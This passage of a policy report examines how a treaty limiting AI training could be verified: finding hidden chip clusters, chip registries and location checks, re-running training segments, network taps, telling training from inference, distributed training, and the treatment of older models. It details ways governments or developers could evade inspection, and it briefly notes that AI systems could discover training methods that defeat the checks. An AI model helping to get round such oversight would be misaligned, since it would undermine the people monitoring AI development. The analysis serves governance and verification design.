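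Power use is also an ambiguous sign, because many other facilities draw as much as an AI data centre. Those that draw 10 megawatts include aluminium smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts, and mines have the same steady load and heavy cooling as AI data centres. Pilz and Heim (2023), cited in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The United States alone has millions of other businesses with power use similar to that of the smaller data centres.

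The draft treaty proposes visiting every site with unusually high power consumption, including all aluminium smelters, to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre. This seems feasible for the largest users because there are few of them, but it stops being feasible at some level of consumption between 10 megawatts and 1 megawatt.

An owner can also avoid the utility altogether by generating power on site. A private power plant used to be suspicious in itself, but some AI companies now build their own because the grid can't supply them fast enough.

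### Inspectors, informants and spies

A data centre is unmistakable from the inside, so a visit settles most doubts about a building. But inspectors need a reason to visit and a right to enter. In the draft treaty, a council approves inspections of suspicious sites. At first it has only two members, the United States and China, and it must reach consensus on any decision to act. If approving an inspection counts as such a decision, either country could block a visit to its own territory.

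Sensors can help inspectors confirm a suspicion once they are near a site, but inspectors can't use them to search a whole country. A seismometer, for example, can pick up ground vibrations from fans and compressors, even from an underground hall, though the owner can damp the vibrations. Monitoring internet traffic is less promising, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building and the owner can disconnect the cluster from outside networks.

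People may be the best source of information about undeclared chips. Building and running a large data centre takes electricians, cooling technicians, hardware sellers and engineers, any of whom could talk to an inspector or an intelligence agency. Police could also pose as buyers or sellers of undeclared chips. The draft treaty rates whistleblowers as very useful for international verification of clusters of every size down to 16 H100s. That looks optimistic for the smallest clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* is probably right that smaller sites leave fewer witnesses, and one person could install and run the two servers needed to hold 16 H100s.

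The draft treaty includes a timetable for the whole search:

- On the first day, authorities start monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents.
- By day 10 they have located those above 1,000.
- By day 100 they have located those above 100.
- The remaining clusters, between 16 and 100, take two years.

A few very large clusters hold most of the chips, so most of the computing power would be monitored within days, even though most of the clusters would not be. Chips from the smaller clusters would move to secure buildings, and their owners could keep using them remotely. But the two years are longer than the 120 days the treaty gives the parties to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit, so a party could do its best to comply and still be in violation for twenty months.

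### When a government does the hiding

Most of these methods work far better for a government searching its own country than for a foreign Verifier. Its police can seize company records, question technicians and search warehouses. If both governments want the agreement to work, they can probably find nearly all the clusters that companies and universities own, given time. The drafters admit that this may not be enough if a government deliberately undermines the search on its own territory. That government would use the same powers to keep a cluster secret.

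*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a Verifier can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents with full confidence, although clusters at the upper end would be difficult to hide. It also concludes that a Verifier would probably find most sites down to about 10,000 if nobody deliberately concealed them. By its own account, the paper's treatment of concealment is thin, and intelligence agencies may have capabilities that outsiders don't know about. But a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could break the draft treaty's main limit, 10²⁴ FLOP per run, about every three days.

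The paper recommends combining satellite images with power data, because a site missed by one may show up in the other. That is sound when nobody is hiding anything, but a capable government would look for a site that both methods would miss. Inside a working smelter, for example, the plant's own heat and electricity use would mask the cluster's. If each method missed 30 percent of sites and their failures were unrelated, together they would miss only 9 percent, but choosing sites that evade both could bring the figure back up to 30 percent.

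The paper also estimates that about a million chips will have no known owner after further tracing, and suggests that the largest hidden cluster should be no bigger than that. This doesn't quite follow, because a hidden cluster could also include chips whose owners are known. Epoch AI knows who owns many chips without knowing where they are, and a government could order an owner to move some of them to a secret site. A company with 500,000 chips could also hide 10,000 by recording them as broken, which is why the draft treaty would have inspectors watch chips being destroyed.

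Timing matters more than any of these refinements. In 2025 MIRI's drafters thought that large secret government clusters probably didn't exist yet, but that governments might build them once they understood what was at stake. Owners have little reason to hide their chips from a future inspector until an agreement is in prospect, and a slow timetable then gives them longer to do it. The drafters therefore want intelligence agencies to begin locating large clusters before there is a treaty. Governments could do much of this without each other's consent, by saving satellite images of building sites and asking their own chip companies to keep complete sales records. Little is lost if negotiators later decide to leave old chips out, but if they include them and nobody has kept the records, the Verifier will have to work out which chips exist after their owners have had time to move them.

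## How can new chips and future training runs be checked?

A Verifier can count new chips before anyone has a chance to hide them. TSMC makes the chips that Nvidia, AMD and Google design, and the Chinese company SMIC makes chips for Huawei, so inspectors would need access to only a few companies' factories. Both Taiwan and China would have to let them in.

### From the factory to the data centre

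Factories print chips on silicon wafers, test them and discard the ones that fail. A wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100. If 45 chips on each wafer worked and the factory reported only 42, it could divert the other three. Inspectors would therefore have to watch both the tests and the destruction of the rejects.

Inspectors could also check the number of new chips by counting memory. Each H100 needs five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of it. If a plant that joins memory to chips received five million stacks and registered only 900,000 H100s, it would have to account for the other 500,000 stacks. Inspectors used a similar balance for uranium in South Africa, but here they could record the stacks received and the chips produced as the work happened.

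After a chip leaves the factory, the Verifier needs to know who has it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends a registry in which owners report every chip they hold, sell or scrap. Chips can change hands several times, which makes the registry harder to keep accurate. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia sells some chips directly to customers, some through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and others through a few big distributors and many small resellers. Under US export rules, Nvidia isn't liable for what happens after a resale unless it knew that the reseller meant to divert the chips. A registry would therefore have to require reports from whoever holds a chip at the time.

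Inspectors can test the registry by picking serial numbers at random and asking to see those chips. If a fraction p of the chips is missing, n checks will find at least one gap with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1 percent of the chips in a registry are missing, 300 random checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, whether the registry lists 100,000 chips or 10 million. But if only 1,000 out of 10 million are missing, the same chance requires about 30,000 checks. Random checks are a good way to detect careless or widely dishonest record-keeping but a poor way to detect one small theft, so the count at the factory has to be right.

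Avellar and Grunewald rate site visits as highly effective but expensive. Video tours cost less, but an owner could stage them or generate the footage with AI. They also suggest asking an owner to send back a particular chip at short notice, which nobody yet does for export controls.

Visits can fail too. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. Avellar and Grunewald write that, according to the indictment, the group put serial-number stickers on non-working replicas to replace servers it had already shipped, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors therefore need to read the labels and check that the machines work.

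### Checking a chip's location with light

A chip's location can also be checked from a distance. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key from the factory and sends it back, and the landmark times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a landmark in Singapore gets a chip's reply 2 milliseconds after sending it a request, the chip is at most 300,000 km/s × 0.002 s ÷ 2 = 300 km away, so it can't be in China.

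An owner can slow down a reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near the landmark. A slow reply proves very little, because a congested network can also cause delay. The check also depends on the key staying secret, since anyone who extracted it could have a computer in Singapore answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough for export controls, which mostly depend on which country a chip is in, but not for an agreement that required chips to stay in monitored buildings. The method also can't track a chip through shipping and storage, when it has no power and can't reply.

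Sources disagree about how soon such checks could start. Avellar and Grunewald think the checks could begin within about a year, using security features that recent chips already have. Rahman writes that the mechanism doesn't exist on current hardware, and that many older chips lack the firmware needed to add it.

Both descriptions partly fit Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a program that owners install on their servers. It estimates location from server data and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) lists three generations of chip that can run it: Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Only Blackwell and Vera Rubin support its cryptographic check that a chip is genuine. The older A100 isn't on the list.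 To check chips like the A100, a Verifier would have to rely on visits and on equipment outside the chip, such as tamper-proof enclosures around the servers.

Fleet Intelligence also sends its data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. An American official might accept that, but a Chinese Verifier checking American data centres would probably want its own landmarks and some proof that the keys were safe.

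### What US rules require

In early December 2026, the United States had no law requiring location checks on chips, but Congress was close to passing one. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had since agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

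The Chip Security Act would cover advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the House Foreign Affairs Committee's version, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for these chips. The mechanism could be an occasional stocktake at the customer's site instead of a feature built into the chip. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee chose not to make location tracking or remote shutdown compulsory. Rehman objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so an owner might have time to prepare.

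Industry lobbying may explain some of this flexibility. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. On 30 November it announced it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. More than 100,000 chips already run it. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalties.

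A Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November covers some existing chips because it regulates how a data centre uses a chip, regardless of when the chip was sold. An overseas data centre can need a licence if it starts using its existing chips to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

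Neither the act nor the rule covers chips that stay in the United States and serve American companies. Those chips make up a large share of the world's total, and they are the ones another government would most want to count under a treaty.

### Checking a declared training run

A chip's location doesn't show what the chip is calculating. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is doing without special tools.

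Yonadav Shavit proposed an early design for such tools in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In his design, firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to show an inspector how the run produced those weights, and governments track the supply of chips so that nobody can build up a large stock outside the system. Later researchers have added ways to check a run without relying entirely on the chip's firmware.

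The Prover begins by committing to its records. It computes a hash of the training code, the data in the order the model will see it, and the random numbers the code will use. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same one. During the run, the Prover also saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals and hashes those. It sends the Verifier only the hashes, which reveal nothing about the model but prevent the Prover from later swapping in different files.

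Next, the Verifier picks some segments of the run at random, each from one checkpoint to the next. The Prover loads the first checkpoint, the code and the data for that segment into a small cluster that both sides have secured. The cluster repeats the training, and either the Verifier compares the result with the hash of the next checkpoint or the cluster compares the two sets of weights. If they match, the declared code and data do produce the second checkpoint from the first.

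The formula for missing chips also works for training segments. If the Prover falsified 10 percent of the segments, 29 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. In a run with 1,000 segments, that means repeating about 3 percent of the training. If the Prover falsified only 1 percent, the Verifier would need to repeat more than a quarter of the run for the same chance. Dividing the run into 100,000 shorter segments would reduce this to 0.3 percent, but each checkpoint of a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes up at least a terabyte, so storing them all would require at least 100 petabytes.

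Comparing the weights is difficult because chips can add the same numbers in different orders and round the results slightly differently, so two runs of the same training may not end with identical weights even if nobody cheats. The Verifier has to either require software that always calculates in the same order, which can be slower, or accept small differences, which could leave room for cheating. Recognising code and data designed to fool these partial repeats is also an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

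In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could show mathematically that the Prover did the declared calculation, without anyone repeating it or the data being revealed. But producing one takes far more computation than the calculation itself, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* ranks cryptographic proofs of training among the least mature methods it reviews. Researchers were still comparing these approaches in May 2026, when more than 100 researchers and engineers met at the workshop described in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

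### Making the chip-hours add up

Even a perfect check of one run doesn't show what else the data centre did, so the Verifier has to compare all the declared work with the available chip time.

Suppose the Prover has a data centre with 10,000 H100s and declares a run of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the size of V4-Pro's pre-training, over 90 days. That many chips provide 900,000 chip-days in that time. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed, the run would have used about 280,000 chip-days. The Prover then has to account for the other 620,000 with other declared jobs, repairs or idle time.

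The Prover could try to hide work by understating how efficiently its chips ran, and even a modest understatement could hide a serious violation. If the chips really reached 50 percent of top speed, the declared run needed only about 225,000 chip-days, leaving about 56,000 for a secret run of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than twice the limit in the draft treaty described earlier. Repeating segments of the run on the same type of chip would help, because the Verifier could time them, but Baker and colleagues still list estimating a job's best possible efficiency as an open problem.

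Cloud companies can supply part of the total. They already record chip-hours, chip types and power use for billing, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes these records as ready to use. But each company has records only for its own customers, and a developer with its own data centre has no outside company to check its figures.

### On-chip attestation

With attestation, a chip uses its secret key to sign a statement of which software it loaded. A genuine signature proves that a particular chip started with approved software, and that software can then log the jobs it runs. Chips such as the H100 also offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says this works today on a limited scale for calculations that aren't very sensitive. Frontier weights are extremely sensitive,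 and protecting them would take large investments in security.

Attestation could give the most detailed view of what a chip does, according to Baker and colleagues, but it requires both sides to trust the chip. China would have to trust a key that an American company installed, and the United States would have to trust Huawei. A software update can't fix tampering in a chip's design or manufacture. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a survey of ways to detect such tampering, and the survey found that none of them was sufficient by itself against a highly capable adversary.

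A chip could also count its own operations. The H100 already has counters for this, but its designers built them to help engineers find faults, and software can access them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a stronger design with 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip, each of which stops working when it has used up its allowance. The blocks would need 40,000 transistors each, or about half a percent of the H100's 80 billion in total. This design would be slow to deploy. The same paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips had the feature, which would be between about 2032 and 2035 if work began now.

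### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Taps between chips could show whether they were exchanging the large updates typical of training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes taps only on the links between a data centre and the outside world. These taps send hashes of the traffic to the Verifier, while the Prover keeps the original data and has to produce any part the Verifier asks for. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, 3,200 random requests would have a 96 percent chance of revealing at least one false record.

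This would give the Verifier evidence from outside the chip, so it would work with older chips too. It also wouldn't need a processor that both governments trusted. Glass splitters divide the light in the cable, so the Prover can see exactly what the Verifier receives, and neither side can change the other's copy. The design's inventors expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but they have published only a design.

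These taps make it hard to get the results of secret work out of a data centre through its cables, but they don't stop the work itself. The weights of V4-Pro would fit on a portable drive, so somebody also has to guard the doors. The design does little about messages hidden in users' requests, because requests can contain almost any text.

### Power sensors

Electricity meters give the Verifier an independent estimate of how hard the chips worked, which it can compare with the declared chip-hours. Data centres already have these meters, and Baker and colleagues think that finer sensors could be added to existing chips. If the measured power use is much higher than the declared work would need, the owner will find it hard to explain the difference.

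But power readings show how much work the chips did, not what kind. Training a model can use power in much the same way as simulating the climate. Training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, drew only about 150 kilowatts on average, which would be too little to notice in a modern data centre's total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm. Finer sensors would also need protection from tampering, and the Verifier would need a trusted cluster to measure how much power each declared job should use.

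### Telling training from inference

Some agreements might let developers keep serving existing models while restricting new training. A Verifier would then have to distinguish training from inference. Communication between chips used to offer a fairly clear sign, because chips constantly exchange weight updates during pre-training, while most of what needs to leave a rack of servers during inference is text.

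*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* illustrates how much less data inference sends between racks than training does. Google had about 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion tokens a month, or roughly 6,000 tokens (about 20 kilobytes) a second for each rack of 100 H100-equivalents. High-speed cables between racks can carry some 400 gigabytes a second. If a Verifier limited each rack to 100 kilobytes a second, inference could continue, but sending a single 10-gigabyte update would take about 28 hours. A normal training run needs at least thousands of such updates.

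Software can also look for signs of training in records of power use, network traffic and chip activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports classifiers that were 95 percent accurate on ten types of model when nobody was trying to fool them. That accuracy would still produce many false alarms. If 100 of a data centre's 10,000 jobs were training runs, and a classifier mislabelled 5 percent of training runs and 5 percent of other jobs, it would catch 95 training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs.

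Reinforcement learning makes training much harder to distinguish from inference. The model first attempts a large number of problems, and a program scores its answers. The developer then adjusts the weights using the most informative attempts. Producing the attempts is ordinary inference and takes up much of the computation. On a network monitor, a data centre doing this could look like one answering customers' questions.

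A developer could therefore do most of the work on declared chips and adjust the weights on a much smaller hidden cluster. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a developer that has hidden 5 percent of its chips and concludes that current prototypes for checking inference would hardly slow its training. It names three stricter measures, any one of which would probably make training impractical with today's methods:

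- proving that the declared work accounts for more than 95 percent of the computation
- erasing the servers' memory every few minutes, so that an undeclared model can't stay there
- repeating a sample of the declared inference so exactly that less than 0.01 percent of the output could carry hidden data, compared with about 1 percent in current prototypes

Nobody had demonstrated any of these at the required level when the post appeared, although its author later became more optimistic about two of them. The post estimates that they would work for at least a year, because developers would need about that long to find training methods that evade them. AI systems that could do this research might find such methods sooner.

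The 5 percent also matters here, because without hidden chips the developer would have to adjust the weights inside a monitored data centre, where taps between the chips could detect it. A check on future reinforcement learning therefore depends partly on how well the Verifier has searched for undeclared facilities.

### Training spread over many small sites

Pre-training normally needs thousands of chips in one place because the chips have to exchange updates often. Newer methods reduce this traffic. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while. The sites then send each other a compressed summary of what changed, average the changes and continue training. If this works well enough, a developer could train a large model at sites that were each too small to register.

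In a May 2026 study, Rahman, who works at MIRI, estimates how far a well-funded developer could get this way. He tests the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, which exempts groups of chips no faster than 16 H100s. In his simulation, each site has an internet connection of 100 megabits a second, like that of an ordinary home, and the run can last up to two years. The table shows the cheapest way he found to reach various amounts of computation. The last column shows the size of a well-planned run in a single data centre that would produce an equally good model.

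| Computation used for training | Sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent run in one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Rahman concludes that distributed training can get past every existing or proposed compute threshold. That looks right for the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, since two small sites would be enough. The higher rows are less alarming, because going from 34 sites to 4,706 raises the cost more than a hundredfold but gives the equivalent of only about three times as much computation. The gain is small because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and because small sites don't have enough memory for a large model, so the developer has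 to train a smaller one on more data than is efficient. Rahman thinks his measure somewhat overstates the loss from using a smaller model, because developers often train small models for longer to make them cheaper to run.

The figure of 34 sites assumes two years of work. Rahman argues that his conclusion would still hold under a six-month limit, but the same sites could do only about a quarter of the work in that time. At least 136 sites would be needed, and probably more, because efficiency falls as sites are added. More sites would also mean more purchases, more technicians and more people who might reveal them.

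The simulation also goes far beyond any published run of this kind. The largest, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute in the 10²⁵ row. Rahman based his main estimates of lost efficiency on models with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then extrapolated them to up to 250 times as many copies. He usually chose pessimistic values, and Covenant-72B did better than some of them. But he also assumes that the developer has enough fresh data and that every site finishes its work on time. His results seem reliable for a few dozen sites but much less certain for thousands.

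Rahman thinks monitoring the internet for this traffic would be nearly useless. A site needs less than 40 megabits a second, which is below the average upload speed of an American home, and encryption hides the content. He has more confidence in a chip registry with location checks, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. He also proposes limiting the memory of each unregistered site as well as its speed, which he estimates would raise the cost of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP by about half. He rates the registry as highly effective against private groups but only moderately so against governments, because they can make or smuggle chips and keep their workers quiet.

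Old chips would weaken the registry for as long as they kept working. In the row for Llama 3.1-405B, the cheapest hardware is 31,250 A100s, which have a lot of memory for their speed and which Nvidia's location tool doesn't cover. A developer could also add old, unregistered chips to new ones and take a run over the limit without the registry showing it. Even an agreement that applied only to new training runs might therefore require a record of where the A100s were.

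Hardly any developers currently have a reason to spread a training run over many sites. For a 10²⁵ FLOP run, doing so costs about three times as much as using one site, and crossing the EU's threshold only brings extra duties. A ban would give developers a much stronger motive to split up their runs.

### Runs that finished before monitoring began

The checks on training all need records made during the run. Hashes have to reach the Verifier during training, and a network tap can only copy traffic as it is sent. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* also requires the Prover to store the original data for as long as it may have to prove compliance, because the data can't be recovered from its hash.

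For a run that ended before an agreement, the Verifier would have only the records the developer happened to keep. Suppose a company trained a model in 2025 and still has the code, the data in the right order and a full set of checkpoints. Inspectors could rerun random segments of the training, and if they found that these files lead to the finished weights, that would be good evidence of how the company made the model. They would also have to consider whether the company had put the records together afterwards, because a hash made in 2027 shows only that a file existed by then.

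Few developers are likely to have kept everything. Checkpoints take up a lot of space, and companies have little commercial reason to store thousands of them after training ends. Without them, inspectors might have to repeat the whole run. They would also need the same version of the software, and perhaps the same type of chip, to get comparable results.

Complete records of one run wouldn't show that the company had declared all its runs. Old electricity bills and cloud invoices might show that 10,000 chips were busy for three months, but not whether they trained one model or two. A Verifier could interview the staff and compare their accounts, but it couldn't repeat a run that nobody had recorded.

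A commenter under *a system overview for near term low trust ии compute* suggests checking inference and auditing models after training until better methods are ready. Such an audit can test what a finished model does, but it can't reliably show how much computation went into it or which other models the developer made along the way.

Developers could make future audits easier by keeping these records before any agreement exists. A company could save the code, data order and checkpoints for each large run and deposit their hashes with an outside body, which would record the date without seeing the files. If a treaty took effect in 2028, inspectors could then check a run from 2027 almost as well as a new one, provided the company had declared it. They couldn't tell whether the company had left out another run unless someone had also recorded what the rest of its chips were doing.

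## Should models trained before an agreement be covered?

Missing records of past training runs matter less if an agreement leaves out the models those runs produced. Drafters can exempt these models, register them, limit their further training, control their use, or require their owners to delete them, with each option stricter than the last. A model's developer is usually easy to find, but the people who have downloaded its weights are not, so it helps to consider separately what each group would have to do under each option.

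| Option | What the developer must do | What anyone else with the weights must do |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Nothing | Nothing |
| Register | Report the model, how it was trained and where the copies are | Report their copy |
| Limit further training | Keep new training below a cap | Keep new training below a cap |
| Control use | Refuse certain users or tasks, or run the model only on monitored chips | Run the model only on monitored chips |
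| Delete | Erase the weights and every copy saved during training | Erase their copy |

### Exempting old models

People already depend on existing models for their work, and an agreement that took those models away would lose much of its support. Barnett lists society's growing dependence on AI among the things that could make restraint politically impossible, and would ideally let people keep running the systems they have. Covering existing models could also be unfair, since developers built them under the rules of the time. The law firm Simmons & Simmons makes a similar point in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, calling a delay for older models sensible because companies need time to work out what the Act requires of them.

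Article 111 of the EU AI Act gives older general-purpose models until 2 August 2027 to comply, but no permanent exemption. A "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, is exempt if it reached the market before the high-risk duties begin, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If a public authority uses the system, the exemption ends in August 2030. Companies whose older systems generate text, images, audio or video have until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output as artificial.

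The EU amended the act this year through the Digital Omnibus, which has applied since 27 July, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The amendments moved the cut-off for high-risk systems and added the December deadline, but did not change the August 2027 date for general-purpose models.

Exempting older models makes more sense under a law like the AI Act than under a treaty that stops frontier training. In Europe, newer models will soon overtake the exempt ones, so the exemption will matter less over time. Under a treaty that banned large training runs, the exempt models would remain the most capable in the world for as long as the treaty worked.

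### Registering them

With a register, the Verifier would know which models existed at the cut-off date, so a developer couldn't later pass off a forbidden new model as an old one. The register would also place little burden on developers and take nothing away from users. Barnett wants governments to require reports on what AI systems can do, so that they know when to step in, though he doesn't specifically propose a register of old models.

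The AI Act's duties amount to a kind of registration. By August 2027, the provider of an older model must have documentation of its design, training, data, computing power and energy use ready for the EU's AI Office, and must publish a summary of the training data. If the model counts as a systemic risk, which the act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider must also notify the European Commission, test the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

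Free and open-source models below that line don't need the technical file. DeepSeek-R1, for example, was released in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts its training at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so Europe would probably require only a copyright policy and the data summary from DeepSeek. That is a reasonable concession to open research, but a Verifier would want stricter rules for open-weight models than for closed ones, because it can't trace their copies.

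American state laws require safety reports for new releases. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish one when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model released in 2025 therefore needs no report until its developer substantially modifies it, and the law doesn't define how much change that takes. Developers must report critical safety incidents for all frontier models, including old ones.

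The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation used more than $5 million worth of computing. That clause would have covered some new models that got their abilities from old ones, which can be missed by counting only the FLOP used to train the new model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

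The main weakness of any register is that it lists models, not copies. DeepSeek can report that R1 exists but not who has downloaded it. A register also restricts nobody, so its value depends on what the parties do with it later. If it recorded where a company kept its unreleased weights, that part would have to stay secret because it would also help thieves. These problems seem like reasons to keep the register simple rather than to do without one.

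### Capping further training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, would let people keep running old models but not train them much further. It estimates that by mid-2025 there were already 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, its limit for new training runs, and developers had released the weights of many of them. According to the treaty's notes, it isn't feasible to stop people from using those models, but it is feasible to prevent large modifications. A large modification takes many chips running for days or weeks, and a Verifier can look for that activity.

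The rule depends on an unusually broad definition of post-training. In the draft treaty, any training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect counts as post-training, even if a developer simply resumes pre-training with trillions of new tokens. The cap on post-training is 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new runs. By the drafters' estimate, DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the cap would allow further training of

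10²³ ÷ (3 × 10²⁴) ≈ 3 percent

of the original amount. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro it would be about 1 percent.

Even below the cap, any training run above 10²² FLOP, or about a week on 16 H100s, needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer must show them the code and data beforehand and use only methods from an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, and neither do improvements to prompts, tools or settings, which don't change the weights.

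The cap would probably have stopped an upgrade like DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3's base model to reason through problems, largely with reinforcement learning. The draft treaty's estimates of the compute used to train the two models differ by about 10²⁴ FLOP. Both figures are rounded, so the real difference could be a good deal smaller, but the upgrade probably took several times the cap. The cap would stop fewer upgrades as training methods improved. If the compute needed for a given improvement fell by a factor of three each year, an upgrade that once took ten times the cap would fit under it in a little over two years. The treaty's technical body could lower the cap, and in an emergency its director could do so at once for thirty days. Keeping it lower after that would require both the United States and China to agree.

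The wording may leave a simpler loophole. The cap applies to each "post-training run", and the definitions don't specify whether several runs on the same model count together. A developer could train an old model ten times, using just under 10²³ FLOP each time and nearly 10²⁴ in total. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later runs, but they wouldn't see runs that each stayed below 10²² FLOP. Drafters could fix this by applying the cap to all the training a set of weights has received since the cut-off date, but the Verifier would then need to know each model's training history.

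### A fixed cap or a share of the original?

Under the European Commission's threshold, an outside company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties once the modification uses a third of the original training compute. The more compute the original took, the more training the company can add before those duties apply.

| Training compute of the original model | Draft treaty's cap on further training | Training at which an outside company becomes a provider in the EU |
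|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP (100 percent) | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (DeepSeek-V3) | 10²³ FLOP (3 percent) | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 10²³ FLOP (1 percent) | 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP (0.1 percent) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The two rules differ mostly because they have different purposes. The Commission wanted to decide who should do the paperwork, and to spare the many small companies that adapt someone else's model. A company can legally cross the Commission's threshold, and usually then has to document only its modification. If the model has systemic risk, the company takes on all the heavier duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If the company can't be expected to know how much compute the original took, it can use a threshold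 of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

A fixed cap limits danger better than the one-third rule. A small change to a very capable model can matter more than a large change to a weak one, and the one-third rule allows the largest changes to people who start with the most capable models. The draft treaty's cap also applies to everyone, whereas the Commission's rule exempts the original developer.

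Another approach is to regulate modifications by their results instead of by how much training they take. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), a plan for preventing superintelligence, would require a licence for changes that increase a model's capabilities. Such a licence could cover improvements that take hardly any training, like the two settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, and exempt a long training run that only taught a model Icelandic grammar.

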